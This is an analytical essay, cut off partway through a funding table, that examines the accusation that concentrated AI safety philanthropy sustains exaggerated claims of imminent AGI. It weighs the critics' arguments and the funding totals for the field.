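# The accusation that AI safety funding sustains exaggerated claims of imminent AGI

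## What the accusation claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Estimates of when it will arrive range from a few years to many decades. Critics of AI safety, a field that works to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, argue that money strongly influences the earliest estimates. They say that a small group of philanthropists pays for most of the field, that its jobs and influence depend on the belief that AGI is near, and that the belief therefore lasts whether or not the evidence supports it. Technology investors, officials in the Trump administration and scholars of AI ethics have all made versions of this argument, though the scholars share almost none of the others' politics.

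### The field and its donors

Definitions of AGI differ enough to shift a forecast by years. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly survey by Campos and Schiff of the donors and groups in this area, defines AGI as AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. It also gives OpenAI's definition, which requires only that a system work largely on its own and beat people at most economically valuable work. A system could meet OpenAI's definition but not the stricter one, so two people who agree about the technology could still name different dates. A person's AGI timeline is their estimate of that date, and "short" timelines put AGI within roughly ten years.

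AI safety covers policy work and technical research, such as ways of keeping a powerful system under its operators' control. Its central worry is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up AGI, and the institute turned to the dangers in 2005. This was before the arrival of much larger donors, which Campos and Schiff date to 2015. AI ethics is a separate field, whose researchers study the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

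Many of the early AI safety donors came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Early causes included malaria and farm animals. AI became more prominent as some members adopted longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. EA and AI safety still overlap only partly. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years received much more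 money than AI.

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of the money it has given came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient Giving's employees do much of the work of choosing grants. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, provides most of the money for a smaller grant process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Moskovitz joined in 2026. Sam Bankman-Fried was another major donor until his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. A court later convicted him of fraud.

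### Five links

Few critics set the whole argument out in order. Put together from their various versions, it is a causal chain with five links.

1. A few donors pay for most of the field. The tech-culture scholar Nirit Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money behind hundreds of groups to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, as Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports. People inside the movement worry about concentration too. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety at ten or more times that of almost any other funder.

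2. The money favours people who expect AGI soon. A grant-maker might prefer such people outright, or might pay for projects that make sense only if AGI is close. Campos and Schiff write that steady funding let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels, from fellowships to whole new organisations. That is a broader observation than the accusers need. They have to show that the preferences include short timelines.

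3. The forecasts of the people who get the money are earlier than the evidence warrants. This complaint also has defenders within effective altruism: *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, another post on the movement's forum, describes many short timelines as resting on narratives and ad hoc models. Here the comparison is between a forecast and the evidence for it, and the answer does not depend on who paid the forecaster.

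4. The money spreads those forecasts, by way of reports, journalists, open letters and advice to legislators. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, says that "propaganda money" has reshaped the American debate.

5. The alarm brings back money or power. For a nonprofit the return might be larger grants, more posts or a hearing in government. For an AI company it would be something else. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the motives that cynics impute to the companies, and rejects them all: advertising the product's strength, drawing attention away from present harms, and regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, has power in mind. According to Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*, he accuses effective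 altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

The full accusation holds only if all five claims are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. That figure is probably too low, because the claims are linked: a field that relies on one donor would also adopt that donor's views more easily. Still, a critic could be right about the donors without being right about the claims that follow.

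Some shorter versions of the accusation would still be serious. If grants go mainly to people who expect AGI soon, and AGI is further away than they think, then the field has a bias, even if nobody outside it ever hears the forecasts. The last link in the full accusation completes a loop in which money pays for forecasts, forecasts cause alarm, and alarm attracts more money. Without that loop, there is no reason to say that the funding *sustains* the belief, because the belief would fade once the donors lost interest.

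Proving every link between the funding and the exaggerated claims would still not settle when AGI will arrive, because a badly supported forecast can come true. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a similar point about the risk itself, telling Roytburg that some wealthy people taking the risk from AI seriously is no argument against it.

### Deception, motivated reasoning and selection

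Critics who agree on the chain can mean very different things by it. The harshest charge is deliberate deception. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by a partisan student paper, alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Deception about timelines would require people to announce dates they do not themselves believe. What they publish would differ from what they tell friends or plan their own lives around, and a fair number of people would have to keep quiet about it. The Review's evidence consists largely of ties through old forum accounts, former employers and common donors. Sincere people would have such ties too, so showing deception requires evidence of what the people concerned privately thought.

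Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in favour of a conclusion that one has reason to want, usually without noticing, and it requires no lie. A researcher might quickly accept a test result that suggests AGI is near, then spend a week looking for the flaw in one that suggests it is far off. This version of the accusation is true only if the same person, with the same evidence, would give a later date if their job did not depend on the answer. Someone who thinks that AGI may kill everyone also has a reason to hope that it is far off, so any bias towards an early date would have to come from salary, standing or loyalty to colleagues, and these motives would have to be stronger than that hope.

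The mildest version of the accusation describes a selection effect, in which the choice of who gets grants can skew the views of the funded field even if no individual is biased. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years and 800 expect it later, and that half of the first group and a tenth of the second get grants. The funded group then has 100 people with short timelines and 80 with longer ones. People with short timelines make up 20% of all the researchers but about 56% of those funded, although nobody has changed their estimate. Donors need not intend this, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to apply for money to prepare for it. A grant-maker who never asked about timelines could therefore get much the same result.

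Selection alone does not make the funded group wrong, however. If the 200 expect AGI soon because they have studied the question harder than the other 800, they are probably the better forecasters. The selection effect supports the accusation only if the wider pool's forecasts are more accurate.

Deception, motivated reasoning and selection would affect a researcher's forecasts differently if the researcher left an unrelated job for one that depends on short AGI timelines, and no new evidence appeared in that period. A researcher who was deceiving people would publicly predict an earlier date for AGI but privately expect the same date as before. Under motivated reasoning, both forecasts would move earlier. Under selection alone, neither would change, because the researcher already expected AGI soon before receiving the funding and was hired partly for that reason.

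How a listener should respond depends on which of these is happening. If people are lying, their statements deserve little trust on any subject. If they are engaged in motivated reasoning, their arguments may still be sound, and someone with no stake can check them. If the only effect is selection, their arguments need no special discount, but the number of people in the field who expect AGI soon is weak evidence, because that expectation is what brought them into the field.

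Different versions of the accusation can also be true of different people at once. In a 2023 essay on what he considers a moral panic about AI, Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm a16z, borrowed two terms from the history of alcohol prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believe in the reform, and "bootleggers" stand to gain from it. A movement can contain both. But a critic who calls the whole field a scam and then, when challenged, says only that everyone has biases has replaced a strong claim with a weak one. Evidence that people in the field have biases does not show that the field is a scam.

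### Near and dangerous are different claims

When AGI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous are separate questions. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might think that nobody will know how to control it even then and want research on the problem to start now, so showing that AGI will not arrive by 2028 would not reassure them. Someone who does expect it in 2028 might look forward to cured diseases and invest in data centres. Evidence that AGI is harmless would not change that person's forecast.

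In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls projections of imminent AGI widely off the mark. He also warns that governments are using unreliable AI in war, which he says may kill thousands or millions of people.

Public argument about the donors mixes the two claims, and most of it concerns danger. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Trump's statement that "the robots will not be taking over", which denies a danger and mentions no date. Sacks supports his complaint about propaganda with a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, compared with 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered that AI poses "some unprecedented risks". Forlini reports a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI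 destroys humanity. None of this shows whether the people the donors fund predict that AGI will arrive earlier than it will.

The claims about AGI's timing and its danger are connected in practice. A shorter timeline makes the danger more urgent, and it is easier to raise money for an urgent danger. A bias toward early dates could therefore make the danger look more pressing than it is. Still, there can be good evidence about one claim and none about the other.

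### Why the accusers are not allies

AI ethics critics largely object that concern with unlikely but enormous disasters draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that people, often in marginalised communities, already suffer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. These critics generally want more regulation to make companies answer for the systems they sell today. Sacks wants less regulation, and objects that the groups he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" push for rules that could handicap the United States against its competitors. The two kinds of critic would probably take opposite sides on a bill about discrimination by hiring software.

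The ethics scholars also speak as outsiders to AI safety rather than as disappointed insiders. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, into safety, ethics or a mixture, then mapped their co-authorships. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Campos and Schiff describe resentment that built up as the camps competed for public attention and funding. An ethics scholar who says that safety donors distort the debate may be right, but also has a stake in where future funding goes.

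The accusers even disagree about the alarm's effect. Marcus complains that talk of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and helped make them enormously wealthy, and that people who wanted to slow the technology down therefore sped it up. If he is right about the net effect, investors in those companies have benefited from the alarm. Sacks fears that it will hold the industry back.

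## Who makes the accusation, and how their versions differ

The accusers disagree about what the donors' money buys. Scholars of AI ethics generally think it helps build AGI as well as spread fear of it, while investors and their political allies think it buys regulation. Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, wrote the version that deals most directly with AGI timelines. She focused less on what donors want than on what organisations gain by telling them that AGI is near.

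### One ideology behind the hope and the fear

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI systems, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after leaving Google. She linked effective altruism to the race for AGI in a 2022 essay for *Wired*, and in 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres set out a longer argument in the journal *First Monday*. They ask why so many organisations treat AGI as an obvious goal when nobody has specified what it would be. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its web page about the paper, DAIR mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now", at a price Sam Altman of OpenAI has put at $7 trillion.

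Gebru and Torres point to a family of beliefs they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to give people very long lives, new senses or greatly improved minds. Gebru and Torres trace these beliefs to Anglo-American eugenics, whose supporters ranked people by supposed intelligence and tried to breed a better population. In their account, someone who values intelligence above all else will see a superhuman machine as either humanity's salvation or its end. Either way, AGI looks like the most important project in the world, so a wealthy believer has a reason to pay someone to build it properly.

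Much of the evidence that these beliefs form one family is biographical. In Truthdig's live discussion *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gives the example of Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism whose Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym because spelling out every such person's ties to every ideology made their paper unmanageable. People who share an office probably exchange ideas, but that is weak evidence about how a donor's money affected anyone's beliefs.

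The effective altruist blogger Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label explains anything. One problem is that it fits people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, a leading rationalist, wants all large clusters of AI chips to shut down, as Weiss-Blatt notes in Techdirt's *2023*. Other people with similar beliefs work at the companies that run those clusters. Gebru and Torres can reply that they set out to explain what both groups share, the belief that AGI is possible and enormously important. Still, we can't tell from a donor's TESCREAL beliefs whether the donor will pay to build AGI or to stop it.

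There is some direct evidence that the same money has supported both safety research and companies trying to build the most powerful AI systems they can. According to Roytburg, Open Philanthropy has funded research at OpenAI and Anthropic on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Because the grants were for alignment, they do not show that the donors wanted AGI sooner. To show that, a critic would need evidence that the grants sped up the companies' other work, or that the donors expected them to.

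The ethics scholars also object that fear of powerful AI draws attention away from the harm that existing systems do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper about the risks of language models replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media, which they had themselves recommended. But they thought the letter directed attention to imagined "powerful digital minds" instead of existing harm, and they blamed longtermism for this. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that promises of an AI paradise and warnings of an AI apocalypse both exaggerate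 what the software can do.

Gebru and Torres go further and doubt that AGI is a usable engineering target. Engineers can test a system built for a particular task on that task, but they have no comparable test for a system meant to do everything. If AGI has no clear meaning, neither does a forecast that it will arrive by 2030. Forecasters can partly meet this objection by naming the tasks a system must perform, so the objection is strongest against vague forecasts, whoever paid for them. The dates DAIR mocks also come from chief executives, and people funded by philanthropic grants may give quite different ones.

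Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, blames AI companies and leaves philanthropists out. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the companies with cigarette makers, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by talking about a possible future catastrophe so that documented problems, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small. He points out that several executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them then stopped. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about existential risk and praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed.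 A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

That sequence fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it also fits one in which von der Leyen believed the warning and gave way on the Act for other reasons, such as ordinary lobbying about costs. He thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired. His complaint is entirely about danger, so it does not depend on when AGI arrives.

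AI safety researchers usually answer that people can work on both kinds of harm, and that some methods serve both. A technique for checking whether a model follows its instructions could help someone who audits hiring software as well as someone who fears losing control of AGI. They also point out that Yudkowsky's institute was working on the dangers ten years before OpenAI existed. This is a good reply to the claim that executives invented the worry, but a weaker one to Kayser-Bril, since a company can exploit an idea it did not invent. And even if people can work on both harms, a legislature with limited time may not have done so. To support the distraction claim, critics would need to show cases in which lawmakers or funders dropped work on present harms because of the alarm.

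### Baptists and bootleggers

Investors start from the opposite worry, that fear of AI will slow it down. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 theory of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists gave politicians a public moral argument for America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s, and bootleggers profited because the ban closed the legal bars and shops. The two groups did not have to like each other or even meet.

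In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who fear that AI could destroy humanity and ask for new laws and restrictions. A rich company can pay lawyers and engineers to comply, but startups and open-source volunteers may not be able to. The established companies then face less competition and can charge more, so their chief executives are the bootleggers. Andreessen expects the bootleggers to win because he considers them cynical and the Baptists naive.

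Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and he says the same banks are now much larger. This supports the theory only if the law helped the banks grow, and he does not compare their growth with what would have happened without it.

Andreessen then reclassifies some of the Baptists as bootleggers. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or a grant for spreading AI panic is probably a bootlegger, and he lists AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers as people "paid to be doomers". These people would benefit in a different way from the original bootleggers. Prohibition enriched bootleggers by removing their competitors, but a nonprofit researcher has no product and no such competitors. She gains if people stay alarmed, whether or not a law passes,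 and she might lose her job if a law calmed everyone down. Evidence that AI companies profit from regulation is therefore not evidence about her motives.

Andreessen offers little evidence that anyone is paid specifically to raise alarm. He links to several universities and think tanks, and one link leads to a Stanford report on AI's progress and risks. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, followed that link and found that researchers who already worked at Stanford had looked for, and reported, both benefits and dangers. Stanford paid them to study AI rather than to warn about it. A better test would be whether researchers who conclude that the danger is small lose their grants or posts.

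Andreessen says little about philanthropists in the essay. He calls concern about AI risk a cult that has "pulled in" wealthy donors, including Bankman-Fried. If so, the belief came before the money, whereas the full accusation is that the money sustains the belief. Early believers may have persuaded donors whose grants then sustained the community, but Andreessen does not trace any grants.

He does not argue that AGI forecasts are too early, either. He thinks the fear rests on a category error, because software is not alive and has no goals of its own, and he complains that nobody has proposed a test that could prove the fear wrong. Both objections would apply equally whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2127. He expects AI to advance very quickly if governments allow it, which is rather like the view of the people he criticises.

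### A movement from the top down

Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes a more detailed case against the donors. In the Techdirt article she reports that Musk supplied nearly 90% of the funds of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. She also reports that Open Philanthropy supplied more than 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organised a second open letter that year comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She put total grants across the field at half a billion dollars in that article and at more than $1 billion later. She has mapped hundreds of groups and concludes that donors built this movement from the top down.

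Her percentages show that two important organisations each depended on one source of money, but not who thought of the letters or why people signed them. Weiss-Blatt herself notes that many who signed the call for a pause did not believe that AI threatened humanity's existence and wanted to draw attention to other risks. Musk is also an awkward example of an effective altruist donor, since he owns an AI company.

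Her second argument is that the leaders of effective altruism cared most about AI from the beginning and used global poverty to attract recruits. She makes this claim in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, drawing on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman, who distinguishes the public movement, which raised money for things like malaria nets, from a core that worried about existential risk.

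Most of the evidence comes from the effective altruism movement's own forums. In 2011 an influential member said a careers organisation should talk about "lives saved" in public and discuss existential risk with committed members. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it might bring people into "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander, who now writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, supported AI risk charities but thought their supporters should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its recruitment as a funnel, and said getting a few people all the way through mattered more than moving everyone along one stage.

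These remarks are good evidence that some influential people played down what they cared about most. Others in the movement disliked this. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, wrote that the gap between the public material and the core's real views made him uneasy, and a 2019 guide for members warned that mentioning only the less controversial causes could mislead newcomers. Weiss-Blatt reads the guide as an attempt to avoid appearing deceptive, but it could equally be an attempt to stop misleading people.

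The same remarks are poor evidence that money created the belief. In 2012, four years before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority, MacAskill wrote that if one takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing it matters far more than relieving poverty. Jonas Vollmer, who worked for a fundraising group in the movement, said in 2018 that the group put long-term causes first but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. A group trying to please the general public would have chosen poverty, although one donor as rich as Moskovitz can make up for thousands of small ones. Keeping quiet in public is also unlikely to start a panic, so both of Weiss-Blatt's arguments can be right only if the leaders had changed their approach by 2023.

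Hardly any of this criticism is about when AGI will arrive. Weiss-Blatt comes closest when she quotes Connor Leahy, of the AI company Conjecture, who said he was not even sure humanity would "get out of this decade". She presents the statement as an example of extreme rhetoric, but does not compare it with other forecasts or connect it to a grant. A critic would have to do both to show that money had made his forecast earlier.

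### From grants to public opinion

Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's research to make a political argument. Roytburg reports that in a November 2025 post on X, Sacks claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, and that Americans distrust AI because of it. His argument holds only if donors paid for the message, the message reached the public, and the public changed its mind as a result. As evidence for the last step, he cites the poll in which people in China were far more positive about AI than Americans were, but the two countries differ in many ways besides philanthropy. Better evidence would show whether Americans' opinions changed after the campaigns began, and whether they changed more among people who saw the campaigns.

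Matthew Adelstein, the student who defends effective altruism, replied that the public mostly worries about cheating, bias and job losses, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If the donors had manufactured the public's fears, one would expect the two sets of fears to match. The objection is reasonable, but the *Politico* poll on the risk that AI destroys humanity suggests that they overlap more than he allows. People can hold several fears at once, and neither poll shows where those fears came from.

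Adelstein also called the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than its accusers describe. Weiss-Blatt's map contains hundreds of separate university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and groups that use similar language need not be coordinating. This is evidence against a plot, but weaker evidence against the charge of dependence, because groups that never speak to one another may still need the same donor to renew their grants. Each would then have its own reason to avoid disappointing that donor.

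Open Philanthropy replied that it is not hostile to technology. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that scientific and technological progress has greatly improved people's lives and that much of the organisation's work is about such progress. The spokesperson added that AI could speed up science and economic growth, and that people across the political spectrum share the concern about its risks. The statement responds to what Sacks said but does not address whether the organisation prefers applicants who expect AGI soon.

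Shyam Sankar's essay, which *The Free Press* published in September 2026, is more about power than publicity. He regards effective altruism as the ideology behind the AI safety movement, according to the Free Press Journal, and offers Bankman-Fried as a warning. Before his conviction, Bankman-Fried said he would give away his fortune to protect humanity. His case shows that talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest, but not that the researchers who took his grants were hiding anything.

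Sankar opens with Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sankar is responding to a warning with a date, but his own complaint is about panic and control. A reader could accept all of it and still expect AGI before 2030.

### Taylor's "timelines scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, argued in "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019) that anyone raising money for AI work does better by saying that AGI is near, because funders have more reason to pay now for something that will matter soon. If funders respond this way, organisations with early forecasts grow and those with later ones shrink. Her argument does not depend on the money coming from a small circle of donors.

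Taylor thinks other pressures protect the forecasts from criticism. An organisation may say that it has good reasons to expect AGI soon but must keep them secret, because publishing them would help somebody build it sooner. Outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation that says this is being honest. She also examined how AI researchers responded on Twitter to Gary Marcus's criticisms of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and took their hostility as a sign that people in the field discourage sceptics from speaking up. As evidence that the pressures had large effects, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, within ten years.

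Taylor's argument about incentives depends on her separate judgement that the technical case for early AGI is unconvincing. She wrote that she would have produced a very different essay, or none, if she had been convinced. Incentives might explain why a mistaken belief survives, but critics first have to show that the belief is mistaken.

Readers who knew the field argued about the essay at length. One objected that the executives' optimism was irrelevant, because most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits and had not taken their dates from industry. Another answered that nonprofits and universities have their own incentives, because they sell advice and people want more of it when a technology seems both promising and dangerous.

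Several readers thought researchers were instead under pressure to predict later dates. AI had already been through "winters", periods when funding collapsed after inflated promises, and researchers who remembered them were afraid of hype. In 2019 it was more respectable to say that AGI was far off. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known researchers in deep learning, had all said something similar. If salaries and reputations can bias a forecast in either direction, we cannot work out the net effect by listing the pressures on one side. Taylor thought the pressure towards early dates was stronger, but we cannot measure the difference from her examples.

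Planning for an early date can also look like believing in one. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI within five years at 20%. She might still spend most of this year preparing for that case, because if AGI takes longer she will have time to prepare later. Someone who saw only this work might conclude that she expects AGI within five years, even though she thinks it 80% likely to take longer. This does not excuse anyone who publishes an inflated probability, but it does mean that a critic should look at the forecast itself and not just at what its author is working on.

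One reader suggested a compromise on secrecy. Researchers could publish their probabilities and say roughly how much these depended on reasons they would not share, so that outsiders could at least score the forecasts afterwards.

Other readers disliked the word "scam", since Taylor was mostly describing unconscious bias. She replied that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the person running it knows what it is. This is true of the flow of money, but people who have fooled themselves may still change their minds when they see better evidence. Six years later, a reader who had shared her doubts about the hype wrote that the enthusiasts of 2019 had been right about where AI was heading, because it had mattered far more in practice than the reader had expected. This counts against the sceptics of the time, but it does not show whether any particular date for AGI was reasonable.

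### Whether the donors want AI built or stopped

None of these critics makes all five claims in the chain about AGI timelines. The table numbers the claims as before: concentrated funding (1), a preference for people who expect AGI soon (2), forecasts that are too early (3), the spread of those forecasts (4) and a return in money or power (5). "Danger" marks where a critic makes a claim about exaggerated danger instead of early dates.

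| Critic | Claims made | What the money or alarm achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru and Torres | 3 (against chief executives), 4, 5 | Builds AGI and draws attention from present harms |
| Kayser-Bril | 4 and 5 (danger), with companies in place of donors | Weakens regulation |
| Andreessen | 2 and 5 (danger) | Wins rules that protect large companies |
| Weiss-Blatt | 1; 2, 4 and 5 (danger) | Wins strict limits on AI |
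| Sacks | 1; 4 and 5 (danger) | Turns Americans against AI |
| Sankar | 5 (danger) | Gives effective altruists control of AI |
| Taylor | 2, 3, 5 | Rewards organisations that predict early AGI |

Gebru and Torres think the money helps build AGI, while Weiss-Blatt and Sacks think it pays people to hold AI back. Each side may be right about some grants. Open Philanthropy has paid for research inside AI companies, and Musk has funded a group that wanted a pause while owning a company that would have had to pause. Donors also disagree with one another, and some probably want people they trust to build AGI slowly, rather than at full speed or not at all. An accusation about what donors want therefore has to name the donor and the grant.

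The critics also accuse one another. Andreessen includes AI ethicists among the people paid to be doomers, and he treats worries about biased or hateful AI output as part of the same panic. By his reasoning, Gebru and Bender are bootleggers too, and being paid discredits their warnings about discrimination as much as it discredits other people's warnings about extinction.

Kayser-Bril and Weiss-Blatt even interpret the same events differently. Kayser-Bril thinks that talk of existential risk helped to weaken the EU's AI Act, whereas Techdirt's article on the bait-and-switch lists the Act among the places where Weiss-Blatt sees effective altruists gaining influence. He attributes the extinction letter of May 2023 to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, while she attributes it to a nonprofit that depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Both are partly right, because the nonprofit organised the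 letter and the executives signed it. Choosing between the two accounts would require knowing whether the executives would have said the same thing without the nonprofit, and whether anyone would have listened to the nonprofit without them.

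## How much money there is and how the totals are counted

The claim that a few donors pay for most of AI safety is the easiest of the five links to check, because the largest funders publish many of their grants. Even so, Weiss-Blatt's total rose from half a billion dollars in December 2023 to $1.6 billion a year later. More than half of the increase came from one cryptocurrency gift that she had left out the first time.

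### From half a billion to $1.6 billion

The first total, which Weiss-Blatt published in Techdirt, covers money that effective altruists had given since 2014 to groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She drew on the movement's own websites and on portals that collect grant records. A second summary came to $883 million. In a post on X, copied in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she explained that neither summary included the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. With that money, she put the totals closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

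When Sacks cited her research, Fortune (2025) gave her figure as more than $1 billion, but she had already put the movement's funding at $1.6 billion in Techdirt's *2024* (2024). An endnote there names two components. Open Philanthropy had given about $780 million in three grant categories: "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The Future of Life Institute had converted a gift of Shiba Inu tokens, a cryptocurrency, into $665 million. These add up to about $1.445 billion, and she does not explain the other $155 million or so.

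Her earlier summary offers a likely explanation, though this is a guess. The endnote gives $735 million as her previous figure for Open Philanthropy. If the $883 million summary used that figure, it also included $148 million from other funders. Adding that $148 million to the two components gives $1.593 billion, which rounds to $1.6 billion.

### Choices that move the total

The institute received the $665 million as a gift, and a group can hold money for years before spending it. The institute made eight grants in 2025, worth $7.08 million in total, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated survey of the field's funders. That is about 1% of the gift. The institute's total spending is higher because it also pays for its own staff and campaigns. Even so, adding the whole gift to other funders' grants mixes savings with spending.

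Excluding the gift lowers Weiss-Blatt's total but strengthens the claim that one donor dominates the field. If the guess about the missing $155 million is right, Open Philanthropy's share of the total is about 49% with the gift and about 84% without it.

The total also depends on whether it includes funding for all catastrophic risks or only for AI. Weiss-Blatt treats the three Open Philanthropy categories as different names for the same thing, but only one of them mentions AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still invites proposals in this area for events about global catastrophic risk and effective altruism in general.

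Counts limited to AI are much lower than $780 million. Campos and Schiff give $330 million in Open Philanthropy grants by 2023, and another count, based on the foundation's grants database, gives about $336 million up to 2024, or 12% of its giving to all causes. Different end dates explain part of the gap. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and starting groups. Adding that to Campos and Schiff's figure gives about $500 million by the end of 2024, still well below $780 million.

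The totals also depend on the period they cover. Weiss-Blatt's $1.6 billion covers about ten years, so it is far more than the field's annual budget in 2024, but slightly less than the budget for 2026 if funders give what Manifund expects. Manifund's Trace database lists $3.5 billion in grants from more than 800 funders, dating back to 2007. That is more than twice Weiss-Blatt's total, but it covers a longer period and many more donors.

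Funders often announce money long before a grantee can spend it. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the record of a $28.7 million grant made in September 2025 to FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. The grant covers three years, so a count of 2025 grants includes the full $28.7 million even though the grant averages less than $10 million a year.

Some promised money never arrives. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave away $132 million in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. When FTX collapsed, about $160 million in grants promised to effective altruist projects went unpaid. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that Anthropic had received $500 million from FTX. That was an investment, but counting it as philanthropy would add as much as Weiss-Blatt's entire 2023 total.

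Money that passes through two funders can be counted twice. If Coefficient gave $1 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, and BlueDot gave all of it to people changing jobs, the two organisations' grants would add up to $2 million, although the original donor gave only $1 million. In 2025, Coefficient awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The effect on the totals is small so far; even if every dollar BlueDot gives away in 2026 came from Coefficient, the double counting would be less than 1% of that year's expected total.

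### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Manifund avoids some of these problems by counting one year at a time and trying to include only AI safety funding. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and come from its table, updated on 1 November 2026. The totals and the combined row for smaller funders are sums of Manifund's entries.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
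| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
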